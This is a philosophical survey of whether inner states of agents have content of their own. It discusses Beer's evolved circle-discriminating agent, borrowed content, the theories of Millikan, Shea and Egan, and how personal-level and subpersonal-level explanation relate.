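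Finally, Beer traced these regions to particular connections. The agent stops in the central region because inhibition outweighs excitation when the middle five sensors, or all seven, are active. One interneuron drives the sweeps in one direction, and during the last sweep another cuts it off early. Beer correctly predicted that disabling the connection between the two at that moment would make the agent go past the circle and end up avoiding it.

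### A network without circle detectors

Beer found nothing in the network that responds to circles or corners as such, no combination of interneurons that stands for an object's width, and no neural counterpart to the decision. The same interneurons become active several times in a trial, for both shapes. He wrote that any meaning their activity has lies in how it affects the agent's behaviour and its response to later input. This view is close to the idea of borrowed content, but Beer offered it as a reason to doubt that "representation" is the right word.

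Beer also had a more general reason for not calling the agent's internal states representations. Psychologists introduced inner representations partly to explain how an animal can respond to the same stimulus in different ways, or act when no stimulus is present. Beer pointed out that any system with an internal state that changes slowly enough can do this, and nearly every physical thing has internal states. If we call all of them representations, the claim that minds use representations becomes uninformative. He was willing to use the word if someone found interpretable inner configurations that stand in for things outside the agent. He also admitted that his task might be too easy to require representations, because the object never leaves the agent's view.

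In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick evolved several new agents with the same kind of network as this one, working from Beer's earlier account of the task. They all relied on width too. The one he analysed avoided a circle as wide as a diamond and caught a diamond as narrow as a circle. But its inner workings differed from the earlier agent's. It ignored a change of shape unless the change came early in the fall, and a small disturbance to either of two interneurons during that period could reverse its response. The activity of every interneuron correlated with the object's width, and Fitzpatrick could find no clear representation among them. In another of his agents, though, a single neuron's activity was high for diamonds and low for circles.

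Fitzpatrick denied that even this neuron has to be a representation for the agent. An observer can read the shape from it, but we would still have to find something in the agent that uses it as a sign of the shape. It is hard to say what such use requires. If whatever uses the sign must understand it, the explanation requires a little person inside the head. If other neurons only have to depend on the signal's accuracy to do their job properly, then the motor neurons might qualify, and a representationalist could fairly call this neuron a diamond detector.

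Beer's result is therefore an existence proof. It shows that an agent can discriminate between two kinds of object without inner detectors for them, but not that other agents lack such detectors. Beer said that nobody had checked how far his findings applied to other agents evolved for the same task. An existence proof can still correct our expectations. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that simple systems can expose mistakes about what certain behaviours require, even if the systems are not cognitive.

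*Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, the abstract of a later talk by Beer, treats information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical lenses on the same system. Beer now asks what kind of explanation each provides and how the two are related, rather than which is right. He and Paul Williams applied this approach to minimally cognitive agents in a 2015 article. An information-theoretic analysis can measure how much an observer could learn about an object's width from an interneuron's activity. But if every interneuron carries some of this information, as Fitzpatrick's correlations suggest, we can't determine from the measurement alone which of them, if any, represents width.

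### A false choice

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble accept Beer's findings about the network but reject what they take to be his conclusion. They first made their argument in a short commentary on his article. In *Mind/body problems?*, they think Beer takes for granted a choice between two views. Representationalism reduces concepts such as knowledge and meaning to inner representations. Eliminativism holds that cognitive science can drop these concepts and describe the agent and its surroundings with equations alone. Because Beer has argued against inner representations, only eliminativism seems to remain.

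They reply that both options rest on the assumption that knowing and meaning, if they exist, must be inside the agent. In their view, people believe in inner representations because they already think of thought as happening in the head. Someone who gives up that picture can say that the agent distinguishes circles from diamonds and mean something about how it deals with falling objects, a claim that a search of the network could not refute.

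This is a good argument against eliminativism. Beer's own experiments show that the agent discriminates, and the lack of a circle detector doesn't undermine that result. It is less clear that Beer is an eliminativist. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble say that he wants to do away with agent-level talk, and they cite his phrase "the mind/brain alone" as a sign that he still locates the mind in the head. But in the sentence containing that phrase, Beer denies that we can study cognitive behaviour as a product of the mind or brain alone. He does write that the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds", but he adds that the distinction arises once the network has its body and environment, and his critics would agree.

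Rejecting the choice doesn't establish their externalism either. A representationalist can agree that this agent discriminates without inner representations, and add that people and frogs use such representations to discriminate. "It distinguishes circles from diamonds" would then be true of all three, but for different reasons.

### Reading the behaviour off the equations

In their thought experiment, de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble doubted that anyone could tell from the equations alone what the agent's complexity is for. But the equations include the object's shape and its position relative to the agent. A mathematician who solved them for many starting positions would find that the horizontal distance between agent and object usually shrinks to almost nothing when the object is narrow, and grows when it is as wide as a diamond. She would have found most of what we mean by catching circles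 without anyone telling her to look for it.

As with the frog in its pond, she could not tell from the equations which results count as mistakes. The equations cover the circles the agent misses, the occasional diamond it catches, and situations that never came up in evolution. For example, when Beer held objects still at a short distance, the agent centred itself under the diamond and moved away from the circle. He set this result aside because the agent would normally have dealt with either object before the object got so close. To sort the results this way, we have to know what selection rewarded and under what conditions.

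But the scoring rule supplies that knowledge, and it is a line of arithmetic about distances and shapes that contains no terms for perceiving or wanting. Given the rule and the conditions of the trials, the mathematician can work out which outcomes are errors. So in this case we can actually write down the reduction to the whole system and its history that seemed possible for frogs. She may have to think of the system as an agent before she sees the score as a *goal*, but that again concerns her understanding.

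### Explanation or label?

Beer wrote circles and diamonds into the scoring rule, so calling the resulting agent a circle catcher may only name what he set out to produce and then had to explain. His observations also raise a problem for de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's explanation of a move to the left, which cites the agent's history of selection and a circle falling on that side. The agent first centres whatever object it detects, so it would have gone left for a diamond too. The object's shape can explain only what the agent does later. The history of selection explains why Beer ended up with a network that has these connections, but not why this network turns when it does.

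However, the agent level includes more than the label. Before he examined any of the network's connections, Beer learned that the agent sweeps beneath objects and judges them mainly by width. These facts about how the whole agent deals with its environment explain things that the label doesn't, such as why the agent avoids a wide ellipse even though it has no corners. They also apply to the agent that Fitzpatrick analysed, which approached objects before it fled or caught them and used the same cue, although its network worked differently. No single set of equations contains that generalisation. It is a better reason to keep agent-level explanation than the thought experiment is, because it doesn't depend on what we find hard to understand.

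The same facts make it uncertain what the agent perceives. In the trials that shaped it, the circles were the only narrow objects. Selection therefore rewarded catching circles and catching narrow things equally, so we can't tell from the history of selection alone whether the agent takes a circle or a narrow thing to be falling.

### An agent that knows better

According to dblp's contents list, *Adaptive Behaviour, Volume 11*, nine commentaries appeared in the same issue as Beer's article. Several dealt with representation, including Shimon Edelman's "But Will It Scale Up? Not without Representations". Beer closed the issue with a reply, "Arches and Stones in Cognitive Architecture".

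One of the nine came from the philosopher Andy Clark, who admired the analysis but questioned how far it would extend. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, he imagines a child playing Beer's task as a video game. She makes a move, sees at once that it is wrong, and can't stop herself. Similarly, someone can read a sign that says not to flush a faulty toilet, understand it, and flush. Both act against what they know. Beer's agent allows no such conflict, because its behaviour is our only evidence of what it judges.

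Beer's method describes neurons, body and environment in the same mathematical terms, which was meant to be its strength. Clark worries that it hides a difference between things that affect what we do and things that affect what we do *by* affecting what we think. He suspects that once we study agents that really know circles from diamonds, we will find states that code for the shapes, though he allows that these might lie partly outside the brain, as when we count on our fingers. He also thinks Beer set too high a standard for decisions by counting one as made only when the agent could no longer be swayed, since people often decide firmly and then change their minds.

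If an agent's judgment doesn't always match its behaviour, a state can be wrong even when the behaviour succeeds. Beer described his agent's errors as a loss of coordination with the falling object, and for this agent that seems to be all they are. But the child might believe that a diamond is a circle and still dodge it by accident, so we need to be able to say that her belief was false even though she did well.

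Clark's example is a strong reason to expect more inner structure in the child than in Beer's agent. We will probably need at least two systems that can conflict to explain how she can recognise her mistake while her hand carries on. The example is a weaker reason to think that one of these systems has content of its own. It is the child who knows that she has gone wrong, and a follower of de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble can say that we credit the inner system with content because of how it helps her to know this.

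### Thermostats and Braitenberg's vehicles

If Beer's agent qualifies for agent-level explanation, it is hard to see why even simpler machines, such as Braitenberg's vehicles, would not. One of these vehicles has two light sensors at the front and a motor on each side, and each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side. A light on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns towards the light. It goes faster as it gets nearer, and looks as though it is attacking. Fitzpatrick reports that Braitenberg thought it much easier to invent such machines than to work out their mechanism by watching them, and that he called this the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention".

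Beer's agent shows how we might accept this warning without giving up agent-level descriptions. Its sweeps look like careful inspection but come from neurons that respond late. Still, the agent does discriminate better because of the sweeps, so the mechanism confirms part of the description. Similarly, the vehicle's wiring confirms that it steers towards lights but doesn't support the idea that it hates them.

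We also mention a thermostat's surroundings when we describe what it does, which is to keep a room warm. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble treat a history of adaptive evolution as sufficient for being an agent. Beer's agent meets that condition, but the condition doesn't settle whether thermostats or designed vehicles are agents.

The condition is too broad as it stands. A frog's retina is also the result of an adaptive evolutionary process. If that were sufficient, the retina would be an agent, and we would lose the distinction between the frog and its parts. A natural fix is to require that selection acted on the thing's own success, and not just on its contribution to the success of something larger. Beer's agent meets this requirement because his scoring rule measured where the whole agent ended up and did not score individual neurons.

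The repaired condition still gives odd results. Suppose an engineer uses a genetic algorithm to choose a thermostat's settings, scoring each candidate by how steadily it heats a room. That thermostat would count as an agent. Another thermostat with the same settings might not count if the engineer had calculated them by hand, although the two would behave identically in every room. It would be strange to explain one by its interactions with the room and the other only by its parts. The purpose of the selected thermostat is also still the engineer's, since he chose what to reward, just as Beer did.

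Some philosophers look for the difference in how a system is organised. *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* rejects behavioural definitions of cognition and proposes adaptive autonomy instead. Roughly, a cognitive system regulates its activity to preserve the structures of sensing and movement that the activity depends on. Thermostats and simple vehicles would presumably fail this test, and Beer's agent probably would too. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble suggest thinking of the circles as food, but nothing in the simulation makes them nourishing. A frog that keeps missing flies will starve, whereas Beer's agent can miss every circle and its network will run as before.

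## Can inner computational states have content of their own?

Beer's agent had nothing inside it that stood for a circle, but most brain researchers expect to find inner states that stand for things. To explain how a person, an animal or an artificial system manages a task, cognitive scientists often posit items inside the system that are about things outside it (Martínez, 2025, *Mental Representation*). They then need to explain what makes an inner item about one thing rather than another. If they can do so without first appealing to what the agent perceives or believes, the content of inner states may not have to come from the agent.

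### One component in two animals

A thought experiment by the philosopher Martin Davies is a good test of whether inner computational states have content of their own. Suppose that a component of an animal's visual system, the visex, works out the depth of surfaces from binocular disparity, the slight difference between the images in the two eyes. Another creature's auditory system has a component with exactly the same physical structure, the audex, which works out certain properties of sounds. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, asks us to imagine swapping the two components. Because they are physical duplicates, the swap should make no discernible difference to how either creature behaves or to what happens inside it.

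Most people would say that the visex's states are about depth and the audex's are about sound. Nothing in the components accounts for that difference. So anyone who thinks the visex represents depth in its own right has to find the source of its content outside its structure.

### Does the agent have only part of the content inside it?

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble attribute to Dennett's 1978 work the view that the content of an agent's intentional states, such as the belief that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, is only part of the content of the computational states inside the agent.

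This idea relies on a distinction in Dennett's *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* between three kinds of access to information. One part of a system has computational access to another part's results if it can use them in its own processing. The users of a computer have public access to its workings when a routine prints some of them out. A person has personal access to whatever she is conscious of. Dennett compares the first two to Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, and Ron Nessen, the White House press secretary. Kissinger had a lot of information to act on, but the public could learn from Nessen only what Nessen knew.

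Dennett wanted to build a subject with personal access out of parts that have only computational access. In his sketch, the units for perception, problem-solving and control all send results to a buffer memory, M, and a speech unit draws on M when the person reports something. A result has to enter M before the person can report it, though many results that enter M go unreported.

He describes an experiment by the psychologists Lackner and Garrett in which subjects heard a different recording in each ear and attended to only one. In the attended ear they heard ambiguous sentences such as "He put out the lantern to signal the attack", which could mean that he extinguished the lantern or that he set it outside. In the other ear, some subjects heard a sentence that resolved the ambiguity, such as "He extinguished the lantern". They couldn't report this sentence, yet they favoured the meaning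 it suggested more than the control group did. Something in them had apparently processed the meaning of words they couldn't report, which suggests how much may go on without reaching the person.

The experiment is good evidence that some inner states have content that is not part of the person's conscious thought, but weaker evidence that this content is independent of the person. We say the hidden process dealt with the meaning of "extinguished" because it changed how an English speaker understood another sentence. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble can accept this, since an inner state may serve an agent's abilities without the agent being aware of it.

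The model also doesn't explain how states get their content. Dennett can say that the visex's results are about depth and become part of the creature's experience if they reach something like M, but reaching M doesn't make them about depth. To explain why they are about depth, he needs a theory of content. According to Roth's *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2015), Dennett already had one in *Content and Consciousness*, where he tied the content of neural events to their function. Roth adds that, on this earlier view, the contents we ascribe to neural events are not thereby contents of the person, and cannot be if they are to help explain what the person does. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a subset, so either Dennett changed his mind or the word "subset" fits his view only loosely.

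### What the users of a signal need

Ruth Millikan developed the link between content and function much further in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and later papers. In her sense, a part of an organism has the function of doing something if the part exists because earlier parts of its kind did that thing and so helped their owners survive and reproduce. Hearts have the function of pumping blood, but not of making a thumping noise.

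A signal, on her account, stands between a producer and a consumer that evolved to work together. The consumer is whatever uses the signal. To find out what the signal is about, we look at the consumer:

1. We identify the consumer's function, which is the effect that led selection to preserve consumers of that kind.
2. We explain how responding to the signal helped past consumers to produce this effect.
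3. We find the condition in the world that this explanation has to mention. The signal's content is that this condition holds.

When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving interrupts their feeding, and it protects them only if there is danger nearby, so the slap means danger. It would mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms, because the content depends on what the diving beavers need and not on what usually causes the slap. This is an advantage over theories that identify a signal's content with its usual cause, since any theory of content has to allow for mistakes.

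The consumers of the visex's output include the systems that guide reaching and jumping. These movements succeed only if a surface is at the distance that corresponds to the visex's state, so that state represents the surface as being at that distance. The success of the audex's consumers depends instead on facts about a sound.

The exchange is harder for Millikan. The transplanted visex now serves consumers that need facts about sound, which suggests that its states represent sounds. But the visex and its new consumers did not evolve to work together, so perhaps its first signals in the new creature have no content, even though the creature hears as well as it did before. Critics make the same complaint about an exact duplicate of a real animal that appeared by accident. The duplicate would behave as the real animal does, but on Millikan's theory its inner states would represent nothing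 because they have no history. Millikan can accept this consequence, since a duplicate heart that appeared by accident would have no evolved function either. It still means that, on her theory, how an inner state works now does not determine its content.

### Relations that a system exploits

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) deals only with representations that are neither conscious nor beliefs or desires, and uses "subpersonal" as a label for them. Shea argues that some mental representations must have content that does not come from anywhere else. The word "cat" is about cats because of what speakers think when they use it. If those thoughts in turn got their content from someone's interpretation, that interpretation would need a source of content too, leading to a regress.

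In his theory, a task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that some process has stabilised. Roughly, an outcome is stabilised when its past effects help to explain why the system produces it now. Evolution can stabilise an outcome, and so can learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. A neural network that learns from feedback could therefore have task functions even though it has no ancestors.

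The second idea is that inner states bear relations to the world that a system can exploit. These include correlation and structural correspondence, where relations among inner states match relations among things outside. Shea's example of structural correspondence is the rat's hippocampus, where some cells fire when the rat is in particular places. The pattern of connections between these cells mirrors the layout of the places, and the rat can use it to find a route. An inner state represents the condition involved in whichever of these relations most directly explains how the system performs its task functions.

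The visex's states correlate with both the depth of surfaces and the patterns of light on the two retinas. An animal's paw reaches a branch because the state that guides the paw correlates with how far away the branch is. The correlation with light on the retinas helps explain this success only because the light also correlates with distance. On Shea's theory, then, the state represents depth. By the same reasoning, the audex's states represent sound. The transplanted visex's states probably do too, since they now correlate with the properties of sounds that explain how the creature performs its auditory tasks.

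One of Fitzpatrick's agents had a neuron that was active for diamonds and quiet for circles. By the same test, the neuron would represent diamonds if its correlation with them helped to explain how the agent avoided them, whether or not anything in the agent understood the neuron's activity.

Shea begins his book with Davies's remark that correlation and function might account for the content of states below the level of belief, but were unlikely to account for belief itself. If Davies is right, the visex can have content of its own, but we would still need a different theory of what it is for John to think that the shop has milk.

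### Are these functions already facts about the agent?

Both theories explain content by something that happens well outside the component. Millikan has to appeal to what the consumers' behaviour did for whole animals in the past. Shea writes that the content of a neural representation connects it with distant features of the environment, "features that the agent reacts to and then acts on". He adds that a neuroscientist who can identify the causes of behaviour in neural terms still needs content to understand why this activity produces that behaviour. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble would agree, so a substantial part of their thesis is common ground. All sides hold that an inner state is about something because of what it contributes to a larger system's dealings with the world.

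Millikan and Shea do not need to attribute content to the whole animal. The functions they cite concern survival, reproduction, learning and success at tasks, and we can describe all of these without saying that the animal perceives or wants anything. The whole animal would then supply the conditions for its inner states to have content without having any content itself. On these theories, activity in a frog's optic nerve can be about a fly even if the frog does not see one.

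Millikan and Shea start from biology or learning to explain inner content. This avoids the circular reasoning of a representationalist who explains perceiving in terms of inner content and inner content in terms of perceiving.

De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble could reply that catching food is something a frog does, so a function that involves catching food is already an agent-level fact. That is true in their broad sense of "agent-level", but it makes the agent level of a frog little more than its biology, and a representationalist has no reason to object to that. The reply is more damaging to representationalism when applied to people. John's evolutionary history doesn't determine that he wants milk today, and someone who describes his shopping by its purpose has probably already mentioned his beliefs and desires.

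Some functions also have little to do with an agent's environment. Dennett points out that our autonomic nervous systems need a great deal of information to keep the body in balance, and that we have virtually no access to it. On Millikan's theory, a nerve signal that helps regulate blood pressure is about blood pressure, even though nobody perceives their own blood pressure in this way and it isn't part of their surroundings. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble must either deny that the signal has content or accept that it derives its content from whatever keeps the agent alive. The second option is more plausible, but it brings their view closer to Millikan's.

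### Mathematical content and the gloss

Frances Egan thinks it is a mistake to look for a natural relation that determines what inner states are about. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she uses "hyper representationalism" for a view she finds in Fodor. On this view, inner states have their contents essentially, they can misrepresent, and some natural relation, perhaps causal or evolutionary, determines what they represent. Egan accepts only the claim that they can misrepresent.

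Egan holds that a computational mechanism has mathematical content essentially, because to say that it computes a function is to take its inputs and outputs as representing the function's arguments and values. For example, a device adds if we can pair its physical states with numbers so that entering the state for n and then the state for m causes it to enter the state for n + m. Its inputs represent the numbers to be added, and its outputs represent their sum.

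Her main example is a filter from Marr's theory of vision, which computes:

∇²G ∗ I(x, y)

- I(x, y) is an array of numbers, which in vision are the light intensities at points in an image.
- G is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped function that blurs the array.
- ∇² is the Laplacian, which measures how the rate of change itself varies from point to point.
- ∗ is convolution, which applies the combined filter at every point of the array.

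The numbers in the array change sharply where the result changes sign. In our surroundings, sharp changes in light often occur at the boundaries of objects, so the filter helps us see. But it would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or as part of an auditory system. Egan thinks it quite possible that every sense has a filter like this.

Egan uses the term "cognitive content" for what we usually call content, such as being about edges or depth, and places it in a gloss that scientists add to the theory. The theory describes the function a mechanism computes, the steps that compute it, the physical states that carry out those steps, and general facts about the environment. According to Egan, these are enough to explain how the mechanism contributes to the creature's success. The gloss connects this explanation to the original question of how the creature can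 see what is around it.

Scientists choose a gloss by considering what the inner states vary with, how the rest of the system uses them, and what readers will find easy to follow. Egan illustrates this with a fable about a visual mechanism called Visua. On Earth, Visua's states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism vary with shadows, and this helps creatures there to see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Readers on Earth find the new edition hard to use. Talk of edges suits them better, but nothing in the mechanism makes it the only correct description.

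Misrepresentation also belongs to the gloss. If Visua responds to a shadow on Earth in dim light as it would to an edge, it has made no mathematical error. We say that it misrepresents the shadow because it has failed at seeing, the task we wanted to explain.

On Egan's view, the visex and the audex are the same mechanism as far as a computational theory is concerned, because they compute the same function. We gloss the mechanism's outputs as representing depth when we explain how one creature sees, and as representing a property of sound when we explain how the other hears. Egan earlier compared such contents to James Clerk Maxwell's picture of lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes, which made unfamiliar equations easier to understand but was not part of their meaning.

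Christopher Peacocke objected that a sequence of states described without their content can't explain how a person comes to be in a state that has content. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, answers that the explanation must combine the description of the mechanism with facts about its normal surroundings. The device would compute the same function anywhere, but this would enable a creature to see only in some environments. This is a good answer about vision if seeing consists in reliably picking up what is where, but anyone who thinks seeing involves more will find the answer incomplete.

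### How much is up to the theorist?

Several philosophers think Egan gives too little weight to cognitive content. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, welcomes her distinction but rejects the idea that only mathematical content belongs in the theory. A recent paper, *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, argues that what a system can itself discriminate and decode limits the contents we may ascribe to it, whatever researchers find convenient. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan argues that Shea, too, gets determinate contents only by relying on pragmatic considerations. Shea has replied to this argument and to her charge that contents explain nothing in his theory.

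The fable about edgedows supports Egan only up to a point. The author in the fable may choose between "edge" and "edgedow" because Visua's states vary with edges on Earth and both words cover edges, but he could not choose just any word. Egan observes that someone might be able to interpret a visual system as calculating the batting averages of the New York Mets, but she later dismisses such interpretations where nothing causally connects the device with what it supposedly represents. "Gloss" is a fair word for the final choice between the few remaining candidates, which the author makes for the reader's convenience. It is misleading for the earlier steps, because causal connections and the creature's use of its states rule out most candidates before convenience is considered.

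Mathematical content may not belong to the component alone either. Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* describes an electronic gate with two inputs. Voltages under 2.5 volts are low, those over 5 are high, and those in between are medium. The output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only high voltages as 1 and the rest as 0, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If we count medium voltages as 1 too, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR.

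Suppose the visex contains gates like this, and vision depends on the first way of grouping the voltages, while the other creature's hearing depends on the second. Shagrir argues that scientists would then describe the visex and the audex as computing different functions, even though they have the same physical structure. The component's purpose, and so some aspect of its content, would help determine what it computes. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir makes the same argument against Egan's more recent work.

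Egan might answer that both components compute a single function with three values, from which we can derive AND and OR. Shagrir anticipates this reply, and thinks that scientists who explain a capacity mention only the structure it depends on and ignore whatever else the same hardware could compute. That seems right about scientific practice, and Egan herself allows that mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale, since scientists prefer to describe mechanisms by functions they already understand. This makes it hard to maintain that a component has its mathematical content independently of how scientists describe it. *Troubles with mathematical contents* makes the related objection that these contents lack the determinacy philosophers expect from any theory of content.

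### Gloss and loan

The accounts give nearly the same answers about what the two components represent. They differ about the reason:

| Account | Visex | Audex | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Depth | A property of sounds | The function of the state, if we add his earlier theory of content |
| Millikan | Depth | A property of sounds | What the consumers of the signal need |
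| Shea | Depth | A property of sounds | The relation that explains success at the system's tasks |
| Egan | The values of a mathematical function, glossed as depth | The same values, glossed as a property of sounds | The capacity that the theorist wants to explain |
| de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble | Depth, on loan | A property of sounds, on loan | What the state enables the agent to do |

Egan is in some ways the closest of these philosophers to de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble. She agrees that an inner state is about the world only because of its part in something the whole creature can do. She also thinks scientists begin with a description of the creature's abilities and have to return to it at the end. But she thinks they can state the theory in between without mentioning what inner states are about. Egan's reason in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* for keeping theory and gloss apart is that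 theorists want a theory that still holds in environments where the gloss does not apply. Her view contradicts the claim that explanations of an agent's parts always need agent-level concepts, but it fits the weaker claim that we need those concepts to say what the parts' states are about.

The two views also differ about what would be true if nobody studied minds. A frog's nerve signals would still help it catch flies, so on the borrowed-content view they would still be about flies, provided we take borrowed content to be real. On Egan's view, the signals would still vary with flies and the frog would still use them, but nobody would be there to provide the gloss that describes them as being about flies.

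Egan's more recent work makes this difference important. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that we always have practical reasons for attributing content to mental states, and that a state of the very same kind could have had a different content or none. Her examples include thinking about Paris or Napoleon, so she is no longer concerned only with components like the visex. But the theorists who provide a gloss have purposes, and a purpose is about something. If their purposes have content only relative to someone else's purposes, we face the regress that led Shea to look for content that does not come from anywhere else. Egan can reply that she is describing what we do when we attribute content, and that the relations that guide us exist whether or not we attribute it. That reply weakens the contrast with Shea, since he uses those relations to explain content.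 De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble avoid the regress by letting agents have content without an interpreter, but they then have to explain what that content consists in.

### Can a part of an agent literally decide?

Scientists often go beyond saying that inner states represent things. They write that a brain area decides, or that a neuron prefers one stimulus to another. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker call this the mereological fallacy, because they think such words apply only to a whole person or animal.

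Bennett and Hacker think that "the brain sees" has no clear sense, so it is neither true nor false. Their argument comes from Wittgenstein and concerns the meaning of words, not experimental results. We learn words such as "see" and "decide" together with the behaviour that justifies using them. Someone who sees a ball follows it with her eyes and reaches for it, and someone who is deciding may hesitate before she chooses. A brain does none of this, so we have no more reason to say that it sees than that it is blind.

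This is persuasive about seeing, but representing is different. Maps and fuel gauges represent things without seeing them, so the visex could represent depth even if nothing inside the animal sees depth. Bennett and Hacker would ask who reads the visex's signals, since a map represents a town only for people who know how to use it. Millikan can answer that the consumers use the signals and don't need to understand anything to do so. A critic who denies that this counts as use needs a better reason than that the consumers are parts of the animal.

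Carrie Figdor defends the literal use of psychological words in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). She argues that when biologists say that fruit flies decide or that neurons anticipate, they often mean just what they say, and that their evidence can justify it. Much of this evidence comes from mathematical models that fit humans and other systems alike. One such model describes a choice between two options as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence:

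x(t + Δt) = x(t) + vΔt + noise

Here x is the balance of evidence at time t, and v is the average rate at which it moves towards one option. The choice occurs when x reaches an upper or a lower limit. If the limits are further apart, choices take longer but are more often correct. Psychologists developed the model to explain people's errors and reaction times, and biologists later found that it also fits fruit flies choosing between odours. Figdor thinks such discoveries teach us what deciding is, and that we shouldn't assume the human case sets the standard for other cases.

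She is right that we can't settle where a word applies just from how we learned it. People learned the word "planet" by looking at lights in the sky, and it turned out to apply to the Earth too. But a shared equation isn't enough to make something a decision. The same equation describes a speck of dust drifting in a narrow channel until it touches a wall, and the speck doesn't decide anything. To describe a decision, x has to stand for evidence, and reaching the limit has to lead to something that counts as choosing. A fruit fly meets these conditions fairly easily, because the whole fly goes one way or the other. A neuron in its brain may follow the equation just as closely, but the evidence it accumulates is about which way the fly should go. So even someone who says that the neuron literally decides must mention the fly to say what the decision is about.

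## How are the two levels related, and is the distinction worth keeping?

An account of an agent's parts has to connect somewhere with an account of the whole agent. José Bermúdez calls the question of how they connect the interface problem, and makes it a central topic of his textbook *Philosophy of Psychology* (2005). For example, we can explain why John reaches for a carton of milk by what he wants or by signals in his nerves, and the problem is to say how the two explanations fit together.

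Autonomists hold that personal and subpersonal explanations must meet different standards, so neither has to match the other. Reductionists think that everyday talk about what a person wants refers to some of the same inner states that a scientist would describe. On a more flexible view, which Bermúdez called co-evolutionary, discoveries about mechanisms can change what we mean by words such as "aware", and everyday descriptions can guide the search for mechanisms.

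### Davidson on the norms of rationality

The best-known argument for autonomy comes from Davidson's "Mental Events" (1970). Suppose John says he needs milk, drives to the shop and walks past the milk. He may have forgotten, seen the price and changed his mind, or never wanted milk at all. Each explanation commits us to other claims about him, and we choose the one that makes him most reasonable overall. Davidson thought this was more than a useful method, because a creature whose states fitted no reasonable pattern would not have beliefs at all. On his view, norms of rationality are therefore part of what makes something a belief.

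A physiologist who assigns a state to John's cortex relies on evidence about cells and doesn't have to ask whether the result makes John rational. If a strict law linked that state to a belief, we would have to ascribe the belief whenever the state occurred, even if it made no sense given everything else we knew about him. Davidson concluded that no strict laws link brain states to beliefs.

He also held that mental events cause physical ones, and that a strict law covers every case of cause and effect. Since no strict law is stated in mental terms, John's noticing the milk must also have a physical description that falls under one. It is therefore a physical event, although the physical sciences cannot identify it as a noticing in their own terms. On this view, explanations can be irreducible even if the things they explain are entirely physical.

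Geology has no strict laws about mountains either, and nobody thinks that mountains are outside the scope of physics in any interesting sense. So the argument depends on the claim about norms. A functionalist can reply that mechanisms can conform to norms. The electronics of a calculator explain why it displays 12 when someone enters 7 + 5, and an engineer can describe them without mentioning correctness. Davidson could answer that the engineer has explained why the calculator displays 12 but not why 12 is right. That is true, but the engineer can still explain a great deal.

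Reductionists usually explain one capacity at a time. Fodor identified believing with a relation to an inner representation, David Velleman proposed that an action is a movement caused by something that plays the agent's role, and Peter Carruthers holds that conscious states are those the brain broadcasts to many of its systems at once. Westfall, in *Constructing Persons*, points out that even if every such proposal succeeded, we would have only a long list of different roles and still wouldn't know why these roles, and not others, belong to the person. A reductionist might not mind, since he can explain what each capacity is without explaining why people group them together.

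### Hurley's attack on the sandwich

Susan Hurley reached a different view of the two levels by thinking about perception and action. In *Consciousness in Action* (1998), she criticised a picture that many philosophers and psychologists took for granted, in which perception is input from the world to the mind, action is output from the mind to the world, and thought lies between them like the filling of a sandwich.

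Perceiving and acting are things that a person does, whereas input and output are directions in which signals travel. Hurley argued against the sandwich picture, which assumes that perception corresponds to input and action to output. When someone with paralysed eye muscles tries to look to the right, the scene seems to jump to the right. The image on her retina is the same as before, because her eyes haven't moved, but her brain has sent the muscles a different command. The brain normally uses such commands to compensate for eye movements, and here it compensates for a movement that never happened. Her perception therefore depends on output as well as input.

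Actions depend on input in a similar way. A driver who keeps her car in its lane on a windy day turns the wheel differently with every gust. We can't identify what she is doing with any fixed series of commands to her arms, because the commands depend on what she sees from moment to moment.

In "Perception and Action: Alternative Views" (2001), Hurley called her own position the two-level interdependence view. At the subpersonal level, signals run in loops, from the senses to the muscles and back to the senses through the world. At the personal level, perceiving and acting both depend on these loops as a whole, so each may depend on the other as more than a means to an end. Despite the name, the interdependence Hurley described is primarily between perception and action rather than between the levels. But her view also has implications for how the levels constrain each other. We can't assume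 that a difference between two things a person does will reappear as a boundary between two parts of her brain. We also can't explain what perceiving is while ignoring how the loops work, which a strict autonomist would do.

This supports de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble's claim of irreducibility with a different argument. Their argument about borrowed content starts from our reasons for ascribing content to inner states, whereas Hurley starts from how nervous systems are organised. If no inner boundary matches the one between perceiving and acting, a reductionist can't pair each perception with a state on the input side. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble criticise a related mistake in research on artificial life, that of identifying an agent's perspective with a component of its architecture. Beer's agent shows why that is a mistake, since it has no stage at which it has finished perceiving but not yet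 acted.

A defender of the sandwich model can say that a copy of the eye command is just another input to the visual system. Hurley could reply that "input" then no longer means what comes in from the world, so little of the original model remains. Still, the experiment shows only that motor commands affect what we perceive. She needs a further argument to show that they are part of perceiving itself.

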